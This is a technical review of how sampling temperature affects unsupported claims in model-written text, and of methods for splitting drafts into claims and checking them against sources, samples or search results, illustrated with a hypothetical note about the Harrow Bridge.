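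Rewriting often removes details. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) had three models rewrite Danish news articles in the style of different news outlets. Under the standard instructions, the rewrites omitted 24% to 38% of the names in their sources and 10% to 28% of the numbers. DeepSeek-V3.2 omitted 25.4% of the names in a set of news agency articles, while journalists adapting the same articles omitted 11.8%. These figures don't measure the effect of temperature.

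The study does show that, across rewriting conditions with different instructions and models, those that made the coverage more varied also tended to omit more names and numbers. Variety from a higher temperature may also come with less detail, so a comparison of drafting temperatures should report how many claims each draft contains and how many are unsupported.

Between 12% and 27% of the names in the rewrites did not appear in the source, compared with 1% to 5% of the numbers. The share of invented names is probably smaller, because the software matched names exactly. If an article has "Mr Juncker" and the rewrite has "Jean-Claude Juncker", exact matching can record one omission and one addition even though both names refer to the same person.

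### Why the results differ

Text length is probably one of the main reasons tests of temperature disagree, because a longer text has more details that could be unsupported. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of an unsupported detail from 1% to 2%, independently for each detail. In a test with one detail per answer, the error rate would rise by one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Among texts with thirty details each, the share with at least one unsupported detail would rise from 26% to about 45%. The two tests would appear to disagree even though temperature had the same effect on each detail.

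A fabrication probe is a direct question about a fact missing from the documents, and a well-trained model may give most of the probability to a reply that they don't contain it. When a model is drafting free text, such as a note on a bridge, the prompt doesn't mention the mayor, so nothing in it draws attention to the gap in the source. This may help explain the much larger difference in Lee and colleagues' open-ended text, where the named-entity error rate was over 12 points higher with top-p sampling than with greedy decoding. Their model was small and from 2022, however, so the size of the difference may not carry over to current models.

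The range of temperatures tested also matters. Roig, Pan and colleagues, Arumugam and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues all stopped at T = 1 or below, so their results can't be assumed to hold at higher temperatures. Suppose a supported token has a probability of 99% at T = 1 and its only competitor, an unsupported token, has 1%. The chance of choosing the unsupported token rises from 0% at T = 0 to 1% at T = 1, then to about 9% at T = 2. A model could therefore look insensitive to temperature in every test up to T = 1 and still make many more errors at T = 2. With a real vocabulary, though, the unreliable tail of low-probability tokens might make the text incoherent first.

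Model size explains less than one might expect about how much temperature affects accuracy. In Roig's test at 32,000 tokens, accuracy varied across temperatures by 8.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and by 7.9 points for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. How a model was trained may matter more than its size, although none of these tests isolates the effect of training.

### Variety from temperature and from prompts

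The case for a high drafting temperature also depends on how much useful variety it provides. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) compared temperature with prompts that ask for variety. Five models each gave five responses to each of 344 prompts, and three judge models counted how many of the five were meaningfully different. The criteria varied by task. Poems had to differ in elements such as tone or plot, and solutions to a mathematics problem had to use different methods. The judges' decisions correlated closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 105 pairs of responses.

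For open-ended tasks, raising the temperature was less effective than naming the kind of variety wanted in the prompt. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, ordinary sampling kept producing river metaphors. Prompting for different creative elements, such as tone, genre and point of view, led to a wider range of ideas. Just asking for different responses was often not enough. In the mathematics problems, it produced no real variety of method, while asking for different strategies yielded two or three methods in five responses.

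The researchers also tested questions with a single correct answer. High temperatures and general requests for variety both led to about two different answers among the five responses, so at least one must have been wrong. When the prompt explained that only the wording could vary, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet gave only one answer.

This comparison tested GPT-4o and Gemini at temperatures up to 2, so it provides rare evidence from above T = 1. It doesn't establish that the higher temperature made the models less accurate. Most of the questions came from SimpleQA, where GPT-4o is right less than 40% of the time, so a model could give one wrong answer at a low temperature and several different wrong answers at a high one. The comparison also used top-p sampling with p = 0.9 throughout, which probably made T = 2 look safer than it would without top-p.

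Specific prompts lower quality only slightly. When the judges graded responses against a checklist written for each task, the more varied responses scored almost as well as the others, though the gap was more noticeable for the open-weight models. The method also requires a model to identify the type of task before choosing an instruction, and the open-weight models often got this wrong. A draft pass doesn't need this step, because the person who writes the prompt already knows the task.

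The checklists did not measure unsupported claims in open-ended text, so a prompt for variety still needs some care. If the source has three sentences, asking for notes that each give different facts would encourage a model to invent some. It would be safer to vary the form and keep the facts fixed, for example by asking for one note that opens with the bridge's length and another written for schoolchildren. Jain and colleagues used their prompts at moderate temperatures, usually 0.5 or 1.0, so the two methods can be combined.

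For short answers from instruction-tuned models at temperatures up to 1, the evidence is fairly firm that raising the temperature usually changes the rate of unsupported claims by only a few points, and that lowering it to 0 does not make a model reliable. In long free text, higher temperatures seem to produce more unsupported claims, but the evidence doesn't give a dependable estimate of how many more, and the tests above T = 1 don't measure this at all. Anyone who wants to draft above T = 1 should first generate texts from the same sources at two settings and compare the number of unsupported claims per text and their share of all claims.

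## Splitting a draft into claims that can be checked

A checker that gives one verdict on a whole text can detect that something in it is unsupported, but not which words to change. Even a single sentence is often too large to check as one unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's biographies contained about 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The note about the Harrow Bridge is one of these mixed sentences, so it would be wrong to accept or reject it whole.

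The usual way to handle partly supported text is to divide it into claims and check each one. A label for partial support wouldn't help much, because it doesn't show an editor where the fault is. Min and colleagues also point out that its definition can be subjective, which leads annotators to disagree.

### From a draft to a list of claims

The splitting stage has four steps:

1. Select the parts of the draft that assert something checkable. Questions, advice and most opinions do not.
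2. Resolve pronouns and missing context, so that "It closed in 2019" becomes "The Harrow Bridge closed in 2019".
3. Split each sentence into claims.
4. Link each claim to the words in the draft that express it.

Steps 2 and 3 can come in either order. In *DnDScore* (2024), biographies written by GPT-4 averaged 77.7 claims each when splitting came first and 79.9 when it came second.

The bridge draft names its subject, so it needs little added context. It contains five claims:

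| Claim | Words in the draft |
|---|---|
| The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. | "in 1931" |
| Mayor Ellis opened the Harrow Bridge. | "by Mayor Ellis" |
| The Harrow Bridge is 212 metres long. | "212-metre" |
| The Harrow Bridge closed in 2019. | "in 2019" |
| The Harrow Bridge closed because of a flood. | "after a flood" |

The second column gives the words an editor would change if the claim failed the check. These words aren't the whole claim. For example, "by Mayor Ellis" is incomplete without "Opened", which the first two claims share.

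Step 4 is necessary for editing a text, but not for scoring it. Many splitters process one sentence at a time, so software can easily record which sentence each claim came from. That isn't precise enough here, because all five claims come from the same sentence. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner et al., 2024) describes an alternative called PropSegmEnt, which marks each claim's tokens in the original sentence. With an ordinary language model, the simplest method is probably to ask for the exact words behind each claim and have software confirm that they occur in the draft.

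The fifth claim depends on whether the splitter takes "after a flood" to mean only that the flood came first or also that it caused the closure. In such a short note, most readers would take it as the cause. The source mentions no flood, so it supports neither reading. If it had mentioned a flood in 2018 without giving a reason for the closure, only the causal reading would be unsupported, and the splitter's choice would determine the verdict.

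### FActScore's atomic facts

FActScore, which Min and colleagues designed to measure the accuracy of long model-generated texts, is the origin of most current splitters. Its unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that contains one piece of information. For a response y with a list of atomic facts A, the score is the share of facts that a chosen knowledge source supports:

f(y) = (number of supported facts in A) / (number of facts in A)

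A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The bridge draft would score 3/5, or 60%, with the five claims above as its atomic facts.

The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT, and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. InstructGPT also drafted each list of facts, and annotators revised the drafts. They split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the boundaries of a single fact are uncertain even in simple biographies.

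Using the score means assuming that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, but Min and colleagues don't recommend the score for nuanced or debatable text. Weighting facts equally also works poorly for editing, because an invented cause for a bridge closure could do more harm than a slightly wrong length.

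Some claims are relevant only if another claim is true. A biography of Ylona Garcia listed three television programmes she had supposedly appeared in, but annotators found support for only one of the appearances. They marked "Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show" as irrelevant because the statement belonged in the biography only if Garcia had appeared in that programme. An editor who removes a claim should also look for others that depend on it, such as a later sentence about Mayor Ellis's speech.

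### Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present a splitter called Claimify. Given a question and a model's answer, it divides the answer into sentences and uses a language model to process each one in three stages.

- **Selection.** The model sees the sentence with up to five sentences on either side. It discards the sentence, keeps it, or rewrites it to retain only the checkable part. In one example, a neutron star's "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second became simply speeds of up to 600 rotations per second.
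- **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. It resolves an ambiguity only if readers would probably agree on the meaning from the question and context. Otherwise, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of it are clear.
- **Decomposition.** The model writes claims that make sense alone and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets are useful because inferred text is less reliable than text taken directly from the sentence.

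Claimify runs the first two stages three times each at a temperature of 0.2, and a sentence must succeed in at least two runs to continue. Decomposition runs once at a temperature of 0.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify and three other splitters on 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. They first checked whether each claim followed from the text. They then measured coverage by dividing sentences into small elements and checking which ones the claims included. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two checkable elements, the number of stars and the number of stripes, while "iconic" can't be checked. A splitter that returns "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" has found a claim in the sentence but missed both checkable elements.

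The third test was whether a claim had enough context to stand alone. In the researchers' example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" omits that Smith was speaking on a podcast about electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of AI and wrongly reject the claim. The researchers therefore wrote a version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both versions and compared the verdicts. Broadly, a claim passed if the extra context did not change the verdict.

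The table shows the results with GPT-4o, using Google Search for the last column.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable elements included | Uncheckable elements not stated | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

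The share of checkable elements that the splitter includes is probably the most important figure for a verification pass, because any it misses go unchecked. Claimify missed about one in eight. DnD missed fewer, but about one in nine of its claims didn't follow from the text. The coverage test slightly favoured Claimify because it left out the sentences that Claimify had failed to disambiguate, which were 3.2% of the total with GPT-4o.

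Claimify's advantage in coverage depends on the model it uses. On macro F1, which combines precision and recall for checkable and uncheckable elements, it was 21 points ahead of VeriScore with GPT-4o but only 0.1 points ahead with Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. Selection contributed most to the GPT-4o result. Removing it lowered Claimify's coverage score from 83.7 to 54.4, while removing Disambiguation lowered it to 75.9. Neither change significantly affected whether claims had enough context.

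### How the choice of splitter changes the score

Wanner and colleagues applied seven splitting methods to the same biographies from twelve models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method that built claims from a grammatical parse and turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". The other six methods scored between 33.0% and 35.3%, even though one produced more than twice as many claims as another. The choice of method can matter more for a single model. GPT-4's biographies scored between 51.1% and 56.1% with those six methods, enough to change how it ranks against a similar model.

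More recent splitters also give similar scores. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared its splitter with two others on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored. With a large Qwen model, their scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2, 8.5 and 9.0 percentage points.

Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with its original sentence before checking it against evidence, and dropping any claim the sentence doesn't support. This is even more important for editing than for scoring, because an unsupported claim from the splitter could cause an editor to delete sound text.

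Trivial or repeated claims are another problem for scores, but they do little harm to edits. *Core* (2024) points out that such claims can inflate a text's factual precision. If a splitter added "The Harrow Bridge is a bridge" and "The Harrow Bridge exists", the draft's score would rise from 60% to 71%, but the draft would still contain the same errors about the mayor and the flood.

### Hard cases

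A causal link can disappear when a splitter separates the two facts it connects. In Claimify's coverage test, for example, the list of elements for a sentence about Google's policy of encouraging employees to spend 20% of their time on projects left out that the policy had led to Gmail, Google News and Google Maps. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) found subtle errors in summaries of scientific papers, including an implied link between two independent findings. A causal link therefore needs its own claim that names both facts. The splitter in *TRUST Agents* (2026) returns a list of causal links and a logical formula along with its claims, which should make causal links harder to lose.

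It is safer to keep a comparison as one claim than to split it. To check "The Harrow Bridge is longer than the Mill Bridge", a checker must find both lengths and compare them. The sentence gives neither length, so a splitter that replaced it with two lengths would have to invent them. The evidence on splitting numerical claims is mixed. On *QuanTemp* (2024), a test set of such claims, splitting improved macro F1 by 31.6%, although splitting too much or too little caused some errors. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that dividing claims into yes-or-no questions reduced accuracy, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues.

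A text can also imply something false without containing a false claim. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, split summaries of books and television episodes into events and reordered the events. GPT-4o mini then wrote a new summary in which each event seemed to follow the one before. In one example, a man's violence appears to be a reaction to a woman's outing with someone else, although it came before the couple broke up.

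The researchers measured how often a checker scored the accurate summary above the misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. With GPT-4o mini, FActScore's method reached 50.5%, while judging the whole text at once reached 64.2%. The individual events in the misleading summary were true, so checking them separately didn't reveal the fault. A verification pass could end by checking the whole text for causes or sequences that the source doesn't support, though the 64.2% result suggests that a small model would still miss many of them.

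A splitter that sets opinions aside doesn't remove them from the draft. If the note called the Harrow Bridge "the town's best-loved landmark", Selection might discard the phrase, and the verification pass would then leave it in place. The designer needs to decide whether opinions that are absent from the source can stay. An opinion can also contain a checkable claim. "Smith's advocacy for renewable energy is crucial" includes the claim that Smith advocates renewable energy. When a text reports someone's view, the claim should keep the attribution. Claimify's coverage test dropped it when it turned a mention of Einstein's recognition that light travels at a constant speed into a plain statement about light.

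Sentences with two readings need similar care. One of Claimify's examples says that CNN praised solar power and then that solar could dominate the US electricity grid within ten years, a prediction that could be CNN's or the writer's. Leaving such a sentence out is reasonable when scoring a text, but in a verification pass it would leave the sentence unchecked. The pass could instead check both readings and accept the wording only if the source supports both. It should also look for missing dates. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous word, so Claimify may not flag it, but a checker can't judge it properly without knowing the period.

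### Splitting too coarsely or too finely

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger illustrate the risks of splitting too little and too much with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the whole sentence is one claim, a wrong year makes the claim fail, and an editor might delete a correct population figure. If the splitter reduces it to "France has a population of 64.5 million", the claim will look wrong when checked against a source that includes the overseas departments.

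TriQua keeps the main statement and attaches separate qualifiers for details such as time, place and cause. The checker evaluates the statement and its qualifiers together but marks which part is wrong. In the bridge note, the main statement would be that the bridge closed, and 2019 and the flood would be qualifiers. An editor could then remove the flood and keep the year.

The number of claims should also depend on the sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that forcing every claim into six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) breaks short claims into fragments too vague to check. A variable-length list avoids this.

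Finer splitting doesn't always make a checker more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy when the model checked two to four atomic facts instead of one claim, although the cost rose two to four times. Results were mixed for specialised checkers, and the paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy. George and Stuhlmüller found a larger benefit for ChatGPT, which classified 71.2% of summaries correctly when it checked claims in separate calls and 63.3% when it listed and checked them in a single prompt. GPT-4 gained less, scoring 76.2% with separate claims and 75.5% when it reasoned through the summary as a whole.

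The evidence given with each claim may explain some of these differences. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.0625 on one dataset when each smaller claim had its own evidence, but made almost no difference when all the claims shared the same evidence. On another dataset, adding noisy smaller claims without matching evidence lowered macro F1 by 0.0672.

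These tests mostly measure whether a checker judges a whole claim or summary correctly. An editor also needs to know which words are unsupported, so splitting can be worth the extra work even when it doesn't improve that judgement. If a checker correctly marks the whole bridge sentence "unsupported", the editor still doesn't know whether to remove the mayor or the length.

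## Checking a claim against evidence

After the draft is split into claims, the checker compares each one with the evidence and assigns a verdict. The verdict depends mainly on which evidence the checker uses and whether it can see the draft.

### The three verdicts

A claim is supported if the evidence establishes it, and contradicted if the evidence establishes something that can't be true at the same time. If the evidence does neither, the verdict is not found. For the note about the Harrow Bridge, the verdicts are:

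| Claim | Relevant words in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. | "opened in 1931" | Supported |
| Mayor Ellis opened the Harrow Bridge. | None | Not found |
| The Harrow Bridge is 212 metres long. | "212 metres long" | Supported |
| The Harrow Bridge closed in 2019. | "closed for repairs in 2019" | Supported |
| The Harrow Bridge closed because of a flood. | "closed for repairs" | Not found |

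The claim that a flood closed the bridge is hard to check because the source gives repairs as the reason. Both could be true, since a flood can damage a bridge and make repairs necessary. A checker could wrongly label the claim contradicted because the reasons differ, or wrongly accept it because floods often lead to repairs. The source would contradict the claim only if it ruled out a flood, for example by describing the repairs as routine maintenance.

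The claim about the mayor is easier to judge, since the source doesn't mention the opening ceremony. An omission contradicts a claim only when the source is complete on that point. If the source listed everyone who had ever served as mayor and Ellis was not among them, "contradicted" would be the right verdict.

Some checkers use only two verdicts. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for controlling chatbots. In its fact-checking step, a model is given the evidence and the chatbot's whole response, and answers yes or no to whether the evidence entails the response. A "no" could therefore mean that the evidence contradicts the response or that it doesn't contain what the response claims. That is enough for a chatbot that withholds doubtful answers, but an editor needs to know which, because only a contradicting source provides a correction.

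Two OpenAI models of the time, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, each reached about 80% accuracy with this prompt. The evidence supported half the test answers, and the other half were convincing rewrites that it didn't support, so guessing would have scored 50%.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A checker can use the source given to the writer, documents from a search, the model's own memory, or further samples from the model.

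| Evidence | What a match shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Given source | The claim is faithful to the source | The source may be wrong or incomplete |
| Retrieved documents | Other texts back the claim | The search may return irrelevant or poor documents |
| The model's memory | The claim fits what the model learned in training | The fact may be obscure or newer than the training data |
| Further samples | The model makes the claim consistently | The model may repeat the same error each time |

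The given source is the obvious choice for the two-pass procedure, because a person can read the same text and confirm the verdict. Checking against it establishes only whether a claim is faithful to the source, not whether it is true. If a real Harrow Bridge had opened in 1932, the checker would still be right to accept "1931", because the source supports it.

Retrieved documents can help check claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A local newspaper archive might confirm that Mayor Ellis opened the bridge, which would change the verdict from "not found" to "supported". The checker then has to judge whether each document is relevant and trustworthy, and whether it concerns the same bridge.

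A memory check gives the model no documents and relies on what it learned in training. This can work for famous facts, such as Juncker's first name, but works poorly for recent events. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 but lists January 2026 as the end of its training data, so even at release the training data did not cover the previous four months.

Suppose a source from May 2026 reports that a bridge has reopened after several years, and the draft repeats this correctly. The model's training data covers only the closure, so a check against the model's memory could label the claim contradicted, and the editor could replace it with outdated information. This would be a false rejection, in which the checker removes or hedges a supported claim. "Not found" would be a better verdict, but nothing in that data marks the closure as out of date. Giving the checker today's date might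 make it more cautious, but it would still have no information about the reopening.

When the source is in the prompt, the checker should rely on it even where it contradicts what the checker learned in training. The NeMo prompt includes an instruction to use only the evidence.

### Agreement among further samples

In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales proposed checking claims without documents by comparing several sampled answers. They reasoned that the samples should agree on facts the model knows and differ on details it invents. In tests on GPT-3's passages about people, the method identified false sentences better than methods based on token probabilities.

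One version of the method prompts the model to judge whether one of the further samples supports a given sentence from the original answer. It repeats this for every sample and combines the results. For the bridge note, most further drafts would include 1931, but they might name several different mayors or none. The draft pass often produces many texts from one source anyway, so there may be no need to generate extra samples.

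*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) shows a model an answer, asks it five times to reconstruct the question, and treats the answer as suspect if the reconstructions differ from the original question. An invented cast list, for example, may lead the model to a different film. On three older models' answers to questions about film casts and book authors, SelfCheckGPT's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on hallucinated answers) ranged from 63% to 71%. InterrogateLLM scored between 67% and 79% with GPT-3 reconstructing the questions. The method suits short answers to a specific question better than a free-form note, which many different instructions could have produced.

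Newer models are often consistent when they are wrong. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested agreement on answers from three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, and from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, usually with ten samples per question. They grouped the samples by meaning and calculated the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples in group k. If five samples named Ellis as the mayor, three named someone else and two named a third person, the entropy would be about 1.03, using natural logarithms. If all ten named Ellis, the entropy would be zero, whether or not Ellis was actually the mayor.

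All the sampled answers fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions that a model answered with a hallucination, depending on the dataset, and semantic entropy can't flag these errors. The 99% comes from synthetic financial texts with similar names and figures. It may overstate how often the samples agreed, because the researchers grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), and two answers that differed only in a year could have ended up in the same group.

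For GPT-5.4, the standard version of semantic entropy did little better than guessing on several datasets. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspect than a random correct one, ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. A model's answers can also disagree without being wrong. For example, a model may give several correct numbers when asked how many people sit on a criminal jury, because the answer depends on the jurisdiction.

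Sampling at a higher temperature produces more disagreement, but it doesn't reliably improve the check. Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers that combined disagreement with token probabilities. The classifiers' average AUROC fell from 0.700 at T = 0.5 to 0.461 at T = 1.2 on one set of questions, but rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on another. Agreement is therefore most useful for choosing which claims to examine more closely. It can't replace a comparison with the source, because every draft can contain the same unsupported claim.

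### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed one of the best-known methods for having a model check its own draft. It relies entirely on the model's memory and has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
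4. It writes a final answer, taking the new answers into account.

In the paper's main example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it correctly answered Chicago, so the final list did not include her. The method depends on the model being more accurate when it answers specific questions than when it writes a long answer. On a similar list task, about 17% of the entries in the drafts were correct, while the model answered about 70% of the specific questions correctly.

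The researchers tested four ways of answering the questions in step 3:

| Form | How the model answers the questions | What it can see while answering |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | It writes the questions and answers in one go | The draft and all earlier answers |
| Two-step | A separate prompt covers all the questions | The questions and earlier answers |
| Factored | Each question has its own prompt | One question |
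| Factor-plus-revise | As in the factored form, then a further prompt for each question compares the answer with the draft | One question while answering, and the draft while comparing |

Hiding the draft matters because a model tends to repeat what is in its context. If the draft reads "Opened in 1931 by Mayor Ellis" and the model is then asked who opened the bridge, "Mayor Ellis" becomes a very likely answer. Without the draft, the model has to answer from its memory or the source. The factored form also prevents a wrong answer to one question from influencing the next.

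The results fit this explanation. When the researchers asked for people of a given profession born in a given city, 17% of entries in the original lists were correct, compared with 29% with the joint form, 36% with the two-step form and 32% with the factored form. On a harder list task, the figures were 12%, 15%, 21% and 22%, in the same order. On the first task, most of the gain came from checking with the draft still in view, and hiding the draft added up to 7 points more. On the harder task, most of the gain came from hiding the draft. Giving each question its own prompt made no consistent difference.

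The wording of a question can also reveal the draft's claim. "Did Mayor Ellis open the Harrow Bridge?" contains the claim, while "Who opened the Harrow Bridge?" does not. On the harder list task, precision in the factored form was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. The researchers also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with facts in yes-or-no questions, whether they were right or wrong. The difference in precision is small and comes from only 55 test questions, but open questions take no extra work.

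The method can be adapted to a supplied source by including the source in each question's prompt. For the mayor, the checker would then answer that the source doesn't name anyone, so the claim would be marked "not found". But when asked why the bridge closed in 2019, the checker would answer "for repairs", which a simple comparison might treat as inconsistent with "because of a flood". The comparison prompt should therefore include the source and the question "Could both answers be true?"

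### What Chain-of-Verification removed

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested the method on biographies, using an automatic version of FActScore. The last two columns are estimates, made by multiplying the average score by the average number of facts.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
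| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-plus-revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor-plus-revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and lost only about half a supported fact per biography, so the score rose because the text contained fewer errors. The explicit comparison with the draft clearly helped, since the factored form without it lost more supported facts and kept more unsupported ones.

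The loss of correct entries was greater on the easier list task. With the two-step form, wrong entries fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but correct entries also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The researchers call this a "relatively small reduction", although it is more than a third of the correct entries. The final step rewrites the whole answer, so the rewriting, rather than a failed check, may have removed some of them. Local editing would avoid that problem.

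Verification can improve precision without reducing recall, the share of all correct answers that the model gave. On questions with several short answers, the factored form raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46.

These tests used Llama 65B, which is far weaker than current models. Some more recent work trains models to check themselves instead of prompting them to do it. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), the training examples contain a first answer, a verification question with its answer, a judgement on whether the two answers are consistent, and a decision to answer or abstain. Training skips the first answer when it is a hallucination, so that the model doesn't learn to repeat it. Across several model families, this cut hallucination rates by 9.7% to 53.3% and reduced recall by 0.4% to 5.7%. The result supports the general sequence of draft, question and comparison,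 but abstaining from a whole answer is easier than repairing part of a text.

### What a low temperature gives the checker

Every model in the Chain-of-Verification experiments used greedy decoding for both the draft and the checks, so the improvements can't have come from checking at a lower temperature. They came from asking verification questions, comparing the answers with the draft and, in most versions of the method, hiding the draft while the model answered. The method might catch more errors in a high-temperature draft, because a greedy check could avoid an error that came only from sampling an unlikely token, but the experiments didn't test this.

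NeMo Guardrails uses two temperatures to check answers to questions without supporting documents. It samples several answers at T = 1, as in SelfCheckGPT, so that they vary, then asks the model at T = 0 whether one of them agrees with the rest. Rebedea and colleagues chose T = 0 to get "the most probable response", and they also use it for the toolkit's other checks.

The researchers tested this check on 20 questions with false premises, which a model should decline to answer or challenge. text-davinci-003 never did either without the check, which caught 70% of its answers. gpt-3.5-turbo handled 65% of the questions properly without the check and 95% with it. These gains are useful, but the test included no questions with correct answers, so it doesn't show how often the check would flag a good answer. The researchers also didn't try the check at another temperature.

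The main benefit of a low temperature is repeatability. If a verdict changes after someone rewrites the checking prompt, the new prompt is probably the reason, whereas at T = 1 the change could be due to chance. Even at T = 0, a hosted model can occasionally return a different verdict, because small rounding differences on the server can change which token it picks when two are almost equally likely.

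Repeatability helps accuracy only if the checker already gives the right verdict the highest probability. Suppose that, for the flood claim at T = 1, the checker gives "supported" a probability of 0.60 and "not found", the right verdict, 0.40. The table compares this case with one where the probabilities are reversed.

| Checking method | Right verdict has probability 0.40 | Right verdict has probability 0.60 |
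|---|---|---|
| One run at T = 1 | Right 40% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
| Majority of five runs at T = 1 | Right 32% of the time | Right 68% of the time |
| Greedy decoding | Always wrong | Always right |

A majority vote favors the most likely verdict, as greedy decoding does, and with enough runs the two would nearly always agree. For a one-word verdict, voting therefore takes many runs to approximate what a single run at T = 0 gives. It may help more when the checker reasons before giving its verdict, because several lines of reasoning can lead to the same conclusion and greedy decoding follows only one of them.

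A low temperature also doesn't make the checker independent of the writer. If the same model does both jobs, it has the same gaps in its knowledge at any temperature, and it may be more likely to accept an error because it made that error itself. Hiding the draft removes one influence on the checker, and supplying a source document gives it something to rely on besides its memory. A different model may also help if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the writer.

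### A test on model-written news reports

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, compared a check at temperature 0, a majority vote at temperature 1 and a check with search results. They asked GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, for news stories based on false premises, such as a real tennis final on the wrong date or a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. The researchers split the stories into claims by hand and determined which were true. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories.

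| Method | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at T = 0 | 349 (50.1%) | 33 (4.7%) | 315 (45.2%) |
| Majority of five runs at T = 1 | 345 (49.5%) | 42 (6.0%) | 310 (44.5%) |
| One run at T = 0 with search results | 493 (70.7%) | 92 (13.2%) | 112 (16.1%) |

The two methods without search gave almost the same results, even though the vote needed five times as many runs. The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of runs, so it can't show the effect of temperature alone. It does suggest that a checker limited to T = 1 need not be much worse if its verdict is decided by a vote over several runs. According to the researchers, the higher temperature improved results for stable facts, such as a player's nationality, and worsened them for events.

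Without search, GPT-4o's performance depended heavily on how well known the subject was. At temperature 0, it failed to give a correct verdict with sound reasoning for 39% of claims from national and international stories and 80% of claims from local ones. A note about a small-town bridge would resemble the local stories.

With search, GPT-4o gave many more correct verdicts but also nearly three times as many wrong ones. It wrongly rejected 24 of the 165 true claims, up from 4 without search, and wrongly accepted 68 of the 532 false claims, up from 29. The researchers traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing.

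Whether search helps an editor depends on what the editor does with claims GPT-4o couldn't judge. The next table uses the researchers' counts to compare deleting only the claims GPT-4o rejected with deleting the unjudged claims too.

| Evidence and rule | False claims deleted | True claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, rejected claims only | 206 of 532 (39%) | 4 of 165 (2%) |
| Memory, rejected and unjudged claims | 503 of 532 (95%) | 22 of 165 (13%) |
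| Search, rejected claims only | 381 of 532 (72%) | 24 of 165 (15%) |
| Search, rejected and unjudged claims | 464 of 532 (87%) | 53 of 165 (32%) |

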